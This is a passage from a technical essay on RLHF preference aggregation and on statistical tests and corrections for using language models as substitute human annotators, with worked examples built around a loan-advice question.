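Whether any of these outcomes is a failure depends on what the assistant is supposed to do. Suppose each of the hundred raters asks the loan question once and either gets the answer they prefer or doesn't.

| Aim | What the assistant does | Satisfied among the 70 | Satisfied among the 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the majority | Always gives A | 70 | 0 | 70 |
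| Match the population | Gives A 70% of the time | 49 | 9 | 58 |
| Protect the worst-off group | Gives A 50% of the time | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Learn each person's preference | Gives each user their own choice | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If the assistant must treat every user alike, always giving A satisfies the most people. It also keeps careless labels out of the assistant's behavior. But the assistant then follows the majority on every question. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, describes a user who is in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style, and who gets an assistant that is wrong on all three. If three such preferences are independent and each splits 70 to 30, only 34 percent of people are in the majority on all of them.

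Matching the population satisfies fewer people than always giving A, even though it is meant to be fair. The argument for matching is that some decisions depend on the proportions. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where it matters whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. An assistant that voiced only the majority's view would mislead the chain. But for a person asking about his brother, matching makes the advice a random draw, and 42 of the hundred receive the advice they like less. The restaurant chain might also learn more from one reply that states the split than from many replies drawn at random.

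Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue for protecting the worst-off group, following the egalitarian rule in the theory of social choice. They prove that a single reward model must misfit a group with distinctive preferences, and their lower bound on the misfit rises as the group's share of the raters falls. Their method has three steps:

1. Start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's labels.
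2. Retrain each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. During reinforcement learning, find the group whose average reward is currently lowest, update the assistant toward that group's preferences, and check again.

A single reward model trained on two simulated groups of raters predicted the second group's preferences with 70 percent accuracy when the groups were equal in size. When the first group was ten times as large, that accuracy fell to 42 percent, which is worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first group rose from 67 to 72 percent. Tuned versions of Tulu2-7B were then compared with the untuned model. Across three pairs of groups, the version tuned on ten-to-one data won 45 to 46 percent of comparisons when judged by the smaller group's preferences, and the MaxMin version won 56 to 60 percent. The larger groups did no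 worse under MaxMin.

Part of that gain may come from balanced data, since a single reward model trained on equal groups already reached 52 to 54 percent. The experiment used only 50 test prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results. It therefore shows that the method can recover preferences that a language model was prompted to simulate, but real minorities may be harder to find.

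The aim also looks easier to achieve in their other demonstration than it would be on the loan question. There, 80 percent of the simulated raters wanted positive movie reviews and hardly cared about length, while 20 percent wanted short reviews and hardly cared about tone, so a short, positive review satisfies both groups. On the loan question, A and B exclude each other, so protecting the thirty means the seventy lose half of their preferred answers. Finding the worst-off group is also difficult in principle. Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, so adding a constant to one group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged but can change which group appears worst off. And if the method sorts careless or malicious raters into a separate group, that group could end up steering the assistant.

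Gârbacea argues for the fourth aim, learning each person's preferences, because it can help people with minority preferences without making the majority worse off. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 percent over non-personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks. But the table's total of 100 assumes that the assistant knows each user's preferences, and those are hardest to learn for people in the minority. In He and colleagues' simulations of individual raters, accuracy was barely above chance on items where the rater disagreed with the majority.

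Gârbacea disputes the claim that current assistants are good enough, arguing that average satisfaction hides the people they serve badly. Gârbacea also argues that small per-user additions to a shared model keep the cost of personalization down. Gârbacea proposes bounded personalization in response to the objection that personalization would destroy shared standards. Tone, length and level of detail would adapt to the user, while facts and safety rules would stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics would adapt only with safeguards such as user control over the stored profile. The loan question probably belongs in this last category, since it depends on family custom.

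The risks Gârbacea acknowledges are serious. A detailed profile makes manipulation easier and can reveal traits the user never disclosed. An assistant that has learned a user dislikes paperwork may also stop mentioning the reasons for the paperwork, so the user has fewer chances to reconsider.

### When tuned models label the next round

A developer may use a tuned assistant as the simulated annotator for the next round of training. The policy formula gives a rough idea of the effect, assuming that β is 1 and that the model gives A the same probability when judging as when writing answers. The first round starts from even odds and uses the raters' labels, and each later round starts from the model the previous round produced.

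| Round | B's share if the model labels its own later rounds | B's share if people label every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 3.3% |

With self-labeling, each round doubles the log-odds of A. With fresh labels from people, each round adds 0.85, so the minority's answer still declines, but more slowly. Ten such rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one at β = 0.1.

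The decline can be avoided. If the developer restarts each round from the original, even-handed model, the split stays at 70 to 30 at β = 1, though it still becomes more lopsided when β is lower. In theory, the matching regularizer also holds it at 70 to 30. Both methods depend on the judge's labels accurately reflecting its own split. If the judge turned 70 percent into 98, they would hold the split at 98 to 2.

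This calculation is a conjecture about real training, because a model judging answers may not favor them in proportion to how often it writes them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for LLM judges, tested whether judges prefer answers from their own model or its relatives. It measured how much more each judge favored those answers than human labels did, then subtracted the same measure for six unrelated judges. The difference was positive for most pairs of judge and model and most criteria. Self-labeling would therefore tend to reward what the model already writes, but the benchmark didn't train any models on the judges' verdicts.

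*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes studies of training on model-written data, including repeated preference training for mathematical reasoning. In these studies, a narrowing range of behavior accompanied worse performance, and keeping some human-written data helped preserve diversity. The studies measured performance and general diversity, which are related to a minority's share of the answers but don't show how large it is. The *Overview* also warns that optimizing too hard for a high score from an imperfect reward model can amplify the model's biases.

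Language models may also influence later rounds of human labels. Gârbacea cites a 2026 study in which extensive use of language models was associated with a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. If raters' preferences shifted in the same way, new human labels would also contain less disagreement. However, essays written with a model's help don't show what the people who wrote them would choose as raters.

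## Statistical tests for replacing human annotators

A developer who wants to replace human annotators with a language model usually starts by measuring how often its labels match people's. A high match rate is weak evidence that the model can replace annotators, because a judge that ignores the minority matches people more often than people match one another. On the loan question, a judge that always picks A matches a random rater 70 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for two random raters.

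If a share p of raters prefers the more popular answer, a judge that always picks that answer agrees with a randomly chosen rater more often than another human rater does, by (2p − 1)(1 − p). This advantage is zero when raters split evenly or all agree. It peaks at 12.5 percentage points for a 75-to-25 split and is still 8 points at 60 to 40 and at 90 to 10. If 70 percent of raters prefer A and 30 percent prefer B, a judge that gives A on 70 percent of its runs and B on the rest reproduces their split exactly, but it agrees with a random rater only 58 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a judge that always gives A. A developer who compares match rates will choose the second judge, which never gives the minority's answer.

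It is also impossible to tell whether a match rate of 70 percent is good without knowing how well a person would do on the same items. Two statistical tests, developed by teams with several researchers in common, make that comparison.

### Comparing the judge with each rater in turn

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. It works like this:

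1. Set one rater aside. For each item, find what share of the other raters gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the rater set aside.
2. Give a point to whichever of the two has the larger share, or to both if they tie. The average over all items is that party's advantage probability.
3. Run a t-test of whether the judge's advantage probability exceeds the rater's minus a margin, ε. The margin credits the judge for being cheaper.
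4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests at once. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. When they varied the margin for four models, nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset at margins below 0.05, and nearly every one passed at margins above 0.3.

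Suppose three raters answer the loan question. Two pick A, one picks B, and the judge picks A. If the developer sets aside a rater who picked A, the other two are split, so the judge ties with that rater. If the developer sets aside the rater who picked B, the other two both picked A, so the judge beats that rater.

Calderon and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When the labels are categories, the best possible judge always gives the majority label, and its advantage probability is 1. A rater who gives the majority label ties with the judge. Setting aside a dissenter removes one vote for the dissenter's label and none for the majority label, so the judge always matches more of the remaining raters than the dissenter does. For numerical scores, the best judge gives the average rating, even if no rater chose it.

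The test sets raters aside one by one, which is meant to make every rater's perspective count. But the judge gains most of its advantage from raters who dissent. In a hypothetical dataset where every question splits people 70 to 30 and three raters label each one, a judge that always gives the popular answer has an advantage probability of 0.97, against 0.85 for the rater it is compared with. A judge that gives the popular answer on a random 70 percent of questions scores 0.88, the same as the rater. With the margin for crowdworkers, the majority-following judge would usually pass after 30 items, while the judge that mirrors people would need about a hundred for an even chance of passing.

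Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. No model passed on MT-Bench, which is the closest to preference labeling because it is the only dataset in which raters chose the better of two chatbot conversations. This is weak evidence that models can't do the task, because the dataset had only 120 items with about two raters each.

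Calderon and colleagues' results on summaries show that a judge can pass the test by giving nearly every item the same score. Expert raters had scored summaries for factual consistency, and 89 percent of the majority scores were 5 out of 5. Mistral-v3, a small open model whose scores were similarly lopsided, passed on factual consistency, although its scores for the summaries overall had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. The researchers acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass. Their remedy gives more weight to items with rare majority labels, but it does not protect the views of raters who disagree with the majority on a given item.

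For subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech, they suggest giving more weight to items that a single rater flags, giving more weight to raters from minority groups, or using a scoring rule that favors certain labels. Each change requires the developer to decide beforehand whose dissent matters. They didn't test these changes on real data, and they call for other ways to check whether a judge represents a range of opinions.

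### Replacing one label in a panel of three

The Alternative Annotator Test requires a record of who gave each label, and each rater must label at least 30 or so items. Many datasets don't meet these conditions, because crowdworkers often label only a few items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found in *ALTRA-TEST* that 11 of their 20 datasets could not support the earlier tests. Their test needs only three or more human labels per item, from any raters.

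AltRA-Test compares an all-human panel with a mixed panel in which the judge has replaced one person. It uses a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result could vary by drawing many new samples from the data at hand:

1. Draw as many items as the dataset holds, allowing repeats.
2. For each item, draw k of its human labels at random. The default is three.
3. Copy this panel and replace one randomly chosen label in the copy with the judge's.
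4. Calculate the agreement among the all-human panels (R_h) and among the mixed panels (R_m). The default measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.
5. Subtract R_h from R_m and add a margin.
6. Repeat all of this several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95 percent of the repetitions.

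The margin is the loss of agreement that the developer will accept:

margin = c · (k_c / k) · (1 − R_h)

Here c is the tolerated increase in disagreement, which Omar and colleagues set at 0.1, or 10 percent. They chose that value for panels of three, so k_c is 3. The ratio k_c/k adjusts for panel size, because one replaced label affects a smaller share of the pairs in a larger panel. In a panel of three it affects two of the three pairs, and in a panel of ten it affects 9 of the 45.

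With c = 0.1 and three raters, the ratio is 1 and the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement.

| Human agreement (R_h) | Margin | Lowest agreement the mixed panel may have |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 0.28 (MultiPref) | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The test is therefore most lenient where people disagree most. When the panel's agreement is 0.20, a judge may reduce it by two-fifths and still pass. Omar and colleagues intend this, because some disagreement is inherent in subjective tasks. Calderon and colleagues instead recommend a smaller margin when raters agree poorly, because careless raters are easy to match. Which advice suits a dataset depends on whether its disagreement comes from differences in taste or from careless work, and neither test can distinguish the two.

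The margin doesn't cause the harm to minority preferences, though, because a judge that ignores the minority doesn't need it to pass. In the earlier dataset, every question splits people 70 to 30. If each position holds the popular answer half the time, two raters disagree on 42 percent of questions and would disagree on 50 percent by chance, so R_h is 1 − 0.42/0.50 = 0.16. The margin is 0.084, so a mixed panel has to reach about 0.076.

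| Judge | Agrees with a random rater | Agreement of the mixed panel | Passes, given enough items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the popular answer | 70% | 0.32 | Yes |
| Gives the popular answer on a random 70% of questions | 58% | 0.16 | Yes |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.05 | No |
| Always gives the unpopular answer | 30% | −0.21 | No |

The majority-following judge doubles the panel's agreement. The test counts this as an improvement, although all of it comes from removing the thirty's answer.

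Both tests also evaluate a smaller change than developers usually want to make. AltRA-Test replaces one label in three, so on these questions the mixed panel still gives the unpopular answer 20 percent of the time, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0.85 to about 1.39. If a developer takes the pass as permission to stop hiring raters, all 100 labels favor the popular answer and the fitted gap grows without limit.

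### The level of human agreement

The coin-flipping judge in the table fails only narrowly, and it would pass if the raters disagreed slightly more. Omar and colleagues confirmed this problem in simulations with a judge that assigned random labels. The judge never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 6 to 12 percent of runs when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62 to 92 percent when agreement was below 0.05. They therefore advise developers to use the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

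That advice rules out much preference data. If every question split people the same way, the split would have to be at least 72 to 28 for agreement to reach 0.2, so a dataset made up entirely of loan questions falls short. Omar and colleagues used five datasets in which raters chose between generated outputs. Human agreement was 0.28 on MultiPref and ranged from 0.01 to 0.12 on the other four, which covered images, web pages, speech and video. For those four, passing the test gives almost no information about the judge.

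Omar and colleagues distinguish two purposes of human labels. In the first, researchers want a single target for each item, so only the judgment that raters share matters, while in the second they study the disagreement itself. The paper puts model training in the first group and designs its main test for that group. This is reasonable for facts and well-defined classifications, but it fits preference training poorly. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns the size of the reward gap between two responses from the share of people who prefer each one, so labels that record only the shared judgment change that gap.

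### Which judges passed

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on the 20 datasets. Some models can't process images or sound, which left 201 judge-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, which has the model reason before answering, judges passed in 71 pairs (35 percent). When each judge used whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best for it, judges passed in 95 pairs (47 percent). The higher figure is somewhat inflated because each judge had several attempts at the same test.

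Whether a judge passed the test depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every judge passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but with the default prompt none passed on how persuasive an argument is, how severe hate speech is or how lonely a writer seems. On loneliness, the human raters agreed at 0.90, and the best mixed panel reached 0.61. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest judge, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompting method.

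In 49 of the 71 passes, the mixed panel agreed more than the all-human one. On MultiPref, for example, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33. Omar and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model is a better choice than one more person from the same pool. That may be true if the person it replaces would have misclicked. But the majority-following judge in the table also raises agreement, and the test can't show whether a model does so by making fewer mistakes or by siding with the majority.

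The evidence that models passing the test are accurate comes from tasks with a right answer. One dataset of small photographs has known correct labels, which human raters matched 94 percent of the time. Of 45 combinations of model and prompt, nine were at least as accurate as the raters, and eight of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. In the main simulations, which also gave each item one true label, the test accepted judges better than the simulated raters 98 percent of the time and worse ones about 1 percent of the time. These are good results for a test of accuracy, but the loan question has no correct label.

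Omar and colleagues also simulated raters from two groups with different views. A judge that labeled like the larger group passed at high rates. A judge that labeled like the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool, even if it made fewer mistakes than the human raters. When the groups were about the same size, the two judges passed at similar rates.

### Testing each group separately

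Omar and colleagues propose a group-wise variant for developers who want a judge to represent several groups. It runs the same test within each group, drawing every panel only from that group's labels, so the judge has to match a typical member of each group.

They tried this on DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations for safety. The dataset records the raters' age, education, gender and race, which gave 13 overlapping groups. Four models passed against the whole pool: two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna), Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemma 3, a small open model with 12 billion parameters. Only Gemma passed in all 13 groups. Gemini and Terra failed only in the Latinx group, and Luna failed there and in two other groups.

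This shows that a model can pass on the pooled data and still fail in one group, but it is weak evidence that the three models misrepresent Latinx raters. Each model missed the pass mark only slightly. A judge with a 95 percent chance of passing each test would pass all 13 only about half the time if the tests were independent. The three failures are not separate findings either, because all three models were measured against the same 22 people. That group also had the highest internal agreement (0.25), so it had the narrowest margin. In eight of the 13 groups, human agreement was below the 0.2 that Omar and colleagues recommend.

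Testing each group separately requires at least three labels per item from every group, which few preference datasets have. It also can't protect people whose views don't follow the recorded groups. If the thirty who prefer the gift without paperwork are spread evenly over all 13 groups, each group splits 70 to 30, and a judge that always picks A passes in every group. Omar and colleagues considered building panels with deliberately varied labels instead, but concluded that variety alone isn't enough to distinguish a minority perspective from noise.

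### Failing a judge that agrees too much

The equivalence variant needs no group labels. A judge fails if it raises or lowers the panel's agreement by more than the margin. In the dataset of loan-like questions, the majority-following judge fails because it raises agreement by 0.16, more than the margin of 0.084. The judge that gives the popular answer on 70 percent of questions leaves agreement unchanged and passes, given enough items.

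Of the procedures in the two papers, this one comes closest to detecting a judge that drops minority preferences, but it needs far more data. In simulations with a slightly wider margin (c = 0.125), a judge exactly as noisy as the human raters passed 7 percent of the time with 100 items, 36 percent with 200 and 52 percent with 300. A failure is also hard to interpret, because a judge can fail either by being more accurate than people or by ignoring some of them.

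A judge can pass the equivalence test by making two errors that cancel out. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on half the questions and all agree on the rest. On the divided questions, a judge that always gives the majority answer disagrees with a random rater 30 percent of the time, while two random raters disagree with each other 42 percent of the time. If the judge also gets 12 percent of the unanimous questions wrong, its average disagreement equals a person's, so it would pass without ever giving the minority answer on a divided question. A developer could catch this by testing divided and undivided questions separately, but that requires enough raters per question to tell the two apart.

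All these versions use one label per item from the judge. Omar and colleagues leave to later work a test of whether a judge's distribution of labels on each item matches that of human annotators. For the loan question, such a test would check whether the judge chooses A about 70 percent of the time. Until one exists, a developer can validate a judge's typical labels but not how well its labels reflect disagreement among people. If a judge fails a test, a developer can still use its labels after correcting them with a smaller sample of human labels.

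### The raters who set the standard

These tests all compare the judge with whichever raters the developer hired. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined how much that choice matters in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1 percent of pairs. Two raters who disagree have no majority, so Jha's main analysis kept only the 2,885 pairs on which each group was unanimous. The crowdworkers and the experts gave different labels on 23.6 percent of these, counting ties, and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5 percent of comparable items.

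Jha reads this as a difference between kinds of raters, but pools this small would often contradict each other even if they came from the same population. On a question that splits people 80 to 20, when two pairs of raters are each unanimous, they will pick opposite winners 11 percent of the time. On the loan question, they will do so 26 percent of the time. The 9.2 percent is therefore good evidence that two raters are an unstable reference, but it doesn't establish that experts and crowdworkers want different things.

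Averages can hide this instability. Ranking MultiPref's six models by the experts' labels and by the crowdworkers' labels produced the same order. Jha estimates a 28 percent chance that a change of raters would move at least one model in a ranking of six, and an 86 percent chance in a ranking of ten. Reward models learn from individual pairs, so the differences don't average out as they can in a ranking. Jha expects these models to inherit the disagreement between rater pools but didn't train any.

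Jha did test three open-weight LLM judges, and all of them matched the crowdworkers' majority more often than the experts'.

| Judge | Matches experts | Matches crowdworkers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

The tendency is small but consistent, and its cause is unknown. Jha withdrew an early explanation, noise in the labels, because noise should have made the tendency largest for the steadiest judge, and it was smallest there. The judges may have learned from crowdworkers' preferences during their own tuning, but Jha had no training records to check this. A reported match rate with "humans" can differ by several points depending on which humans the developer hired, so a judge near the pass mark could pass against one pool and fail against the other.

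The judges' settings made a larger difference. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed a judge's verdict on 24 to 45 percent of pairs. When Jha changed only one judge's reply format, the judge matched its earlier verdicts just 47 percent of the time. A developer whose judge has passed the test therefore has to run it again after changing the model, prompt or output format.

Testing the judge against each pool separately, as in the group-wise variant, is the obvious way to address the difference between pools. This isn't possible with MultiPref, because AltRA-Test requires three raters per item from each group and MultiPref has only two.

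## Combining simulated labels with a smaller set of human ones

A simulated annotator that fails a replacement test can still be useful if people label some of the same pairs and the developer uses their answers to correct it. Pooling the two kinds of label doesn't correct it. For example, a simulated annotator might label 10,000 variations on the loan question, each pairing an answer that advises paperwork (A) with one that advises a gift (B), and pick A in 98 percent. The developer then pays raters to label 200 of the pairs, one rater to a pair, and 140 choose A. If the labels are pooled, the simulated ones far outnumber the human ones, and a reward model would learn a gap of about 3.6 instead of the 0.85 it would learn from the human labels alone. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that such mixing generally doesn't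 remove a simulated annotator's bias and may even reinforce it.

### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a better use of the 200 labels in 2023, under the name prediction-powered inference. The human labels serve as an audit, which measures how far the simulator is off:

estimate = simulated average on all pairs + average of (human label − simulated label) on the audited pairs

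If a label of A counts as 1 and a label of B as 0, the simulated labels average 0.98. On the 200 audited pairs, the simulator picked A 196 times and the raters picked it 140 times, so the human labels minus the simulated ones average −0.28. Adding this to 0.98 gives a corrected estimate of 0.70. If the developer chose the audited pairs at random, this method is right on average however biased the simulator is, because the simulator's bias enters the formula twice with opposite signs and cancels.

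An estimate can be right on average and still be imprecise. Human labels that split 70 to 30 have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the simulator's labels have a variance of 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. If the simulator's few B labels are unrelated to where the raters chose B, the two variances add up, and the standard error of the combined estimate is √(0.2296/200), or about 3.4 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone give a standard error of √(0.21/200), or 3.2 points, so adding the 10,000 simulated labels makes the estimate slightly less precise.

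The usual fix is to give the simulated labels a weight, λ. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes the human average and adds λ times the difference between two simulated averages, the one on all pairs minus the one on the audited pairs. Setting λ to 0 ignores the simulated labels, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. The best λ and the saving both depend on the correlation between the human and simulated labels on the same pair.

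| Correlation between human and simulated labels | Number of human labels that 200 are worth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 3.2 points |
| 0.22 | 210 | 3.2 points |
| 0.5 | 265 | 2.8 points |
| 0.8 | 537 | 2.0 points |

The highest correlation this simulator could reach with the raters is 0.22, because it picks B on only 2 pairs in 100 while raters pick B on 30. Reaching 0.22 would require the raters to have chosen B on every pair where the simulator did. So a simulator that nearly always gives the majority's answer can replace about ten human labels out of 210, however many pairs it labels. Prediction-powered inference helps when the simulator's answers vary from pair to pair in roughly the way people's do.

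### One average or a share for every pair

The corrected 70 percent is an average over 10,000 pairs. The audit would give this figure if people divided 70 to 30 on every pair, but also if everybody preferred A on 7,000 pairs and B on the other 3,000, say because the users in those 3,000 describe a brother in hospital.

A Bradley-Terry reward model needs the share of people who prefer A for each pair. If people split 70/30 in favor of A on every pair, the model should learn a gap of 0.85 throughout. If they are unanimous on each pair, it should learn a large gap, in favor of A on most pairs and B on the rest. A distributional reward model also needs data on how strongly people feel. The corrected average is enough for other purposes, such as reporting how often people prefer one assistant to another.

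The distinction also limits what a simulator can contribute. If every pair divides people 70 to 30, each label depends only on which rater the developer happened to ask. A simulator given the pair but no information about the rater can't predict that, so its correlation with the human labels is zero and all the information about those labels has to come from the audit.

### What it costs to see a minority

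The number of labels needed to estimate a share p to within a margin m, 95 percent of the time, is

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

For a share of 30 percent, a margin of error of 10 points takes 81 labels, 5 points takes 323, and 3 points takes 897.

Each group needs its own sample, so a developer who wants the same 5-point precision for ten groups needs 3,230 labels, and more if raters arrive at random. If a group makes up 5 percent of the raters, about 6,460 people have to answer to get 323 labels from that group. At the $1.30 a label that Banerjee and colleagues estimated, 323 labels cost about $420. Doing this for each of 10,000 pairs would cost $4.2 million, so developers must pool similar pairs or accept rough estimates of the shares.

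Detecting that a minority exists takes far fewer raters than measuring it. Nine raters will include at least one member of a 30 percent minority 96 percent of the time. For a 10 percent minority, it takes 29 raters to reach 95 percent. A single dissenting label may be a mistake, so a developer would want to ask a few more people before concluding that a minority exists.

Small human samples can also be more accurate than large simulated ones. Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, had six language models answer 15 questions from the World Values Survey as people of various ages, classes and levels of education in Britain, Argentina, the United States and China. They drew small samples of real respondents and counted how often a sample's average was closer than the models' average to the full survey's average. One respondent was closer in 47.5 percent of cases, two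 in 60.8 percent, sixteen in over 86 percent and 128 in 97.6 percent. Most demographic subgroups, though unrepresentative, also came closer than the models more than half the time, including some with only three members.

Those are survey averages, and they show which side came closer but not by how much. The loan question gives a similar curve, though. A single rater's label is either 0 or 100 percent, so it always misses the true 70 by more than the simulator's 98 does. With five raters, the human average beats the simulator 67 percent of the time, and with ten it does so 92 percent of the time. Amin and colleagues found that a better model's estimate of how many women would call a comment toxic was as accurate as labels from three to five women. The number of human raters needed to match a simulator therefore varies with the task, and the developer has to audit the simulator to find that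 number.

### More human labels where the model is worse

If a model misjudges some groups more than others, an audit drawn evenly from all raters wastes part of its budget on groups the model already predicts well. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, estimate a separate average for each demographic group and let the model's errors decide whom to ask next. Their procedure has five steps:

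1. A language model labels every item.
2. Randomly chosen raters label some of the items. In the experiments, this used 100 of a budget of 200 human labels.
3. A small statistical model learns to predict the language model's squared error from the rater's demographic profile.
4. The rest of the budget goes out in batches, with more labels for groups where the predicted error is high. After each batch the error model learns from the new labels.
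5. Each group's average gets the prediction-powered correction. Every human label counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so that the extra labels don't distort the result.

The test used 1,000 politeness ratings and 1,000 offensiveness ratings from a dataset that includes raters' demographic details. The main measure was coverage, the share of 20 trials in which a 95 percent confidence interval contained the group's real average. The oldest raters were the hardest for GPT-5.2 to predict.

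| Method | Offensiveness, aged 50+: coverage | Offensiveness, aged 50+: average error | Politeness, aged 50+: coverage | Politeness, aged 50+: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with a persona | 15% | 28.4 points | 85% | 12.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 with a few examples | 35% | 24.5 points | 75% | 16.3 points |
| Correction, raters chosen evenly | 90% | 5.6 points | 85% | 13.6 points |
| Correction, more raters where the model errs | 95% | 5.2 points | 95% | 11.2 points |

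Correction helped most on offensiveness, where every corrected method cut the error from at least 24 points to between 5 and 6. Averaged over the three age groups, both corrected methods reached 95 percent coverage on that task, compared with 13 percent for personas. Collecting more labels from older raters, as the adaptive method does, added little. The step from 90 to 95 percent is one trial out of 20, and the average error over all age groups was higher with the adaptive method (6.0 points against 3.9). The younger raters lost only about 2 percent of their labels, far too few to explain the higher error. A more likely cause is the unequal weighting in step 5, which adds random error. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore present the adaptive method as a way to help particular groups, not as a general improvement.

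They repeated the test on ratings of sarcasm, where the model mispredicted 38 percent of Black evaluators' labels and 23 to 30 percent of other ethnic groups' labels. The adaptive method collected an average of 31.7 labels from Black evaluators, against 22.9 with even sampling, but the average error in estimates for this group fell only from 8.7 to 8.2 points. A modest gain is to be expected, since by the arithmetic above, 31.7 labels estimate a 30 percent share to within about 16 points and 22.9 labels to within about 19. The adaptive method's coverage was at least 95 percent for every ethnic group, whereas coverage with even sampling fell to 85 percent for Asian evaluators and 75 percent for those of mixed ethnicity.

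The method collects more human labels from groups where the model makes more errors, and these aren't always minorities. On offensiveness, it collected fewer labels from Black raters than even sampling did (6.8 against 9.0). The model's errors hardly differed between groups on two other datasets, about irony and hate speech, so Mehrotra and colleagues didn't run the method on them. A developer can check for such differences with the opening random sample before committing the rest of the budget.

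The error measure also fails to separate poor prediction of a group from disagreement within it. A divided group will show high error even if the model predicts its average perfectly, since no single label can match people who disagree. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that the method will oversample such groups, which might be useful to a developer looking for hidden disagreement. But if the thirty raters who prefer the gift are spread evenly over age, race and education, nothing in their profiles would lead the method to collect more labels from them.

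### Correcting the training itself

Xia and colleagues apply the audit to the training objective instead of to an average. The Bradley-Terry loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is −log(logistic(d)) for a label of A, where d is the reward gap. For a label of B it is larger by exactly d. The simulator's 2 percent of B labels therefore produce an average loss of

−log(logistic(d)) + 0.02d

On the audited pairs, raters choose B 28 percentage points more often than the simulator does, so the correction adds 0.28d. The total is then −log(logistic(d)) + 0.30d, which is smallest at a gap of d = 0.85. The simulated labels alone would have given 3.89. With the correction, the developer recovers the raters' split as well as the answer most of them prefer.

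That holds if all the pairs are alike. Suppose instead that 9,000 of the 10,000 pairs are easy, with 98 of 100 people agreeing on each, and the other 1,000 resemble the loan question. If the reward model can't tell the two kinds apart, it will learn a single gap of about 3.0, too large for the contested pairs and too small for the easy ones. If it can, it will have only about 20 audited labels from contested pairs to learn from. An estimate from 20 labels could easily put the share preferring A anywhere from 50 to 90 percent, which corresponds to a gap between 0 and 2.2. So in practice the correction recovers a distribution only for kinds of question that the audit sampled well and the reward model can recognize.

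Xia and colleagues also account for the fact that human labels often come from an older dataset whose answers a different model wrote. They weight each audited pair by how much more likely the current model is than the older one to write those two answers. This is the right adjustment for their purpose, but it can shrink a minority's influence. If the older model advised a gift in 20 percent of its answers and the current one does so in 4 percent, a human label on a pair with one gift answer and one paperwork answer counts as about a quarter of a label (1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24). A label on two versions of the paperwork answer counts as 1.44 labels.

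Their theorems bound how far the trained model can fall short of the best one available. The bound depends on the simulator's bias, the accuracy of the weights and the complexity of the model. A variant that drops the Bradley-Terry formula reaches the smallest large-sample error achievable by any regular method with the same data. In experiments on movie-style sentiment, summarization and dialogue, both methods beat plain mixing and came close to a model trained entirely on human labels. *DeDPO* (2026) reports that a similar correction for diffusion models, which many image generators use, matched or exceeded training on human labels alone.

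These guarantees apply to the estimated chance that a human rater in the audit prefers one answer to another, so dissenting labels count in full. If the audit consists of majority labels, the guarantees still hold, but the estimate recovers the majority preference.

An unbiased correction also has a floor. Frankel and colleagues prove that, unless the simulated labels track the human ones perfectly, its error depends on the number of human labels and no quantity of simulated labels can push it lower. They propose accepting some bias in return for less random error. Their rule gives the human labels the weight

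a = B² / (B² + S/n)

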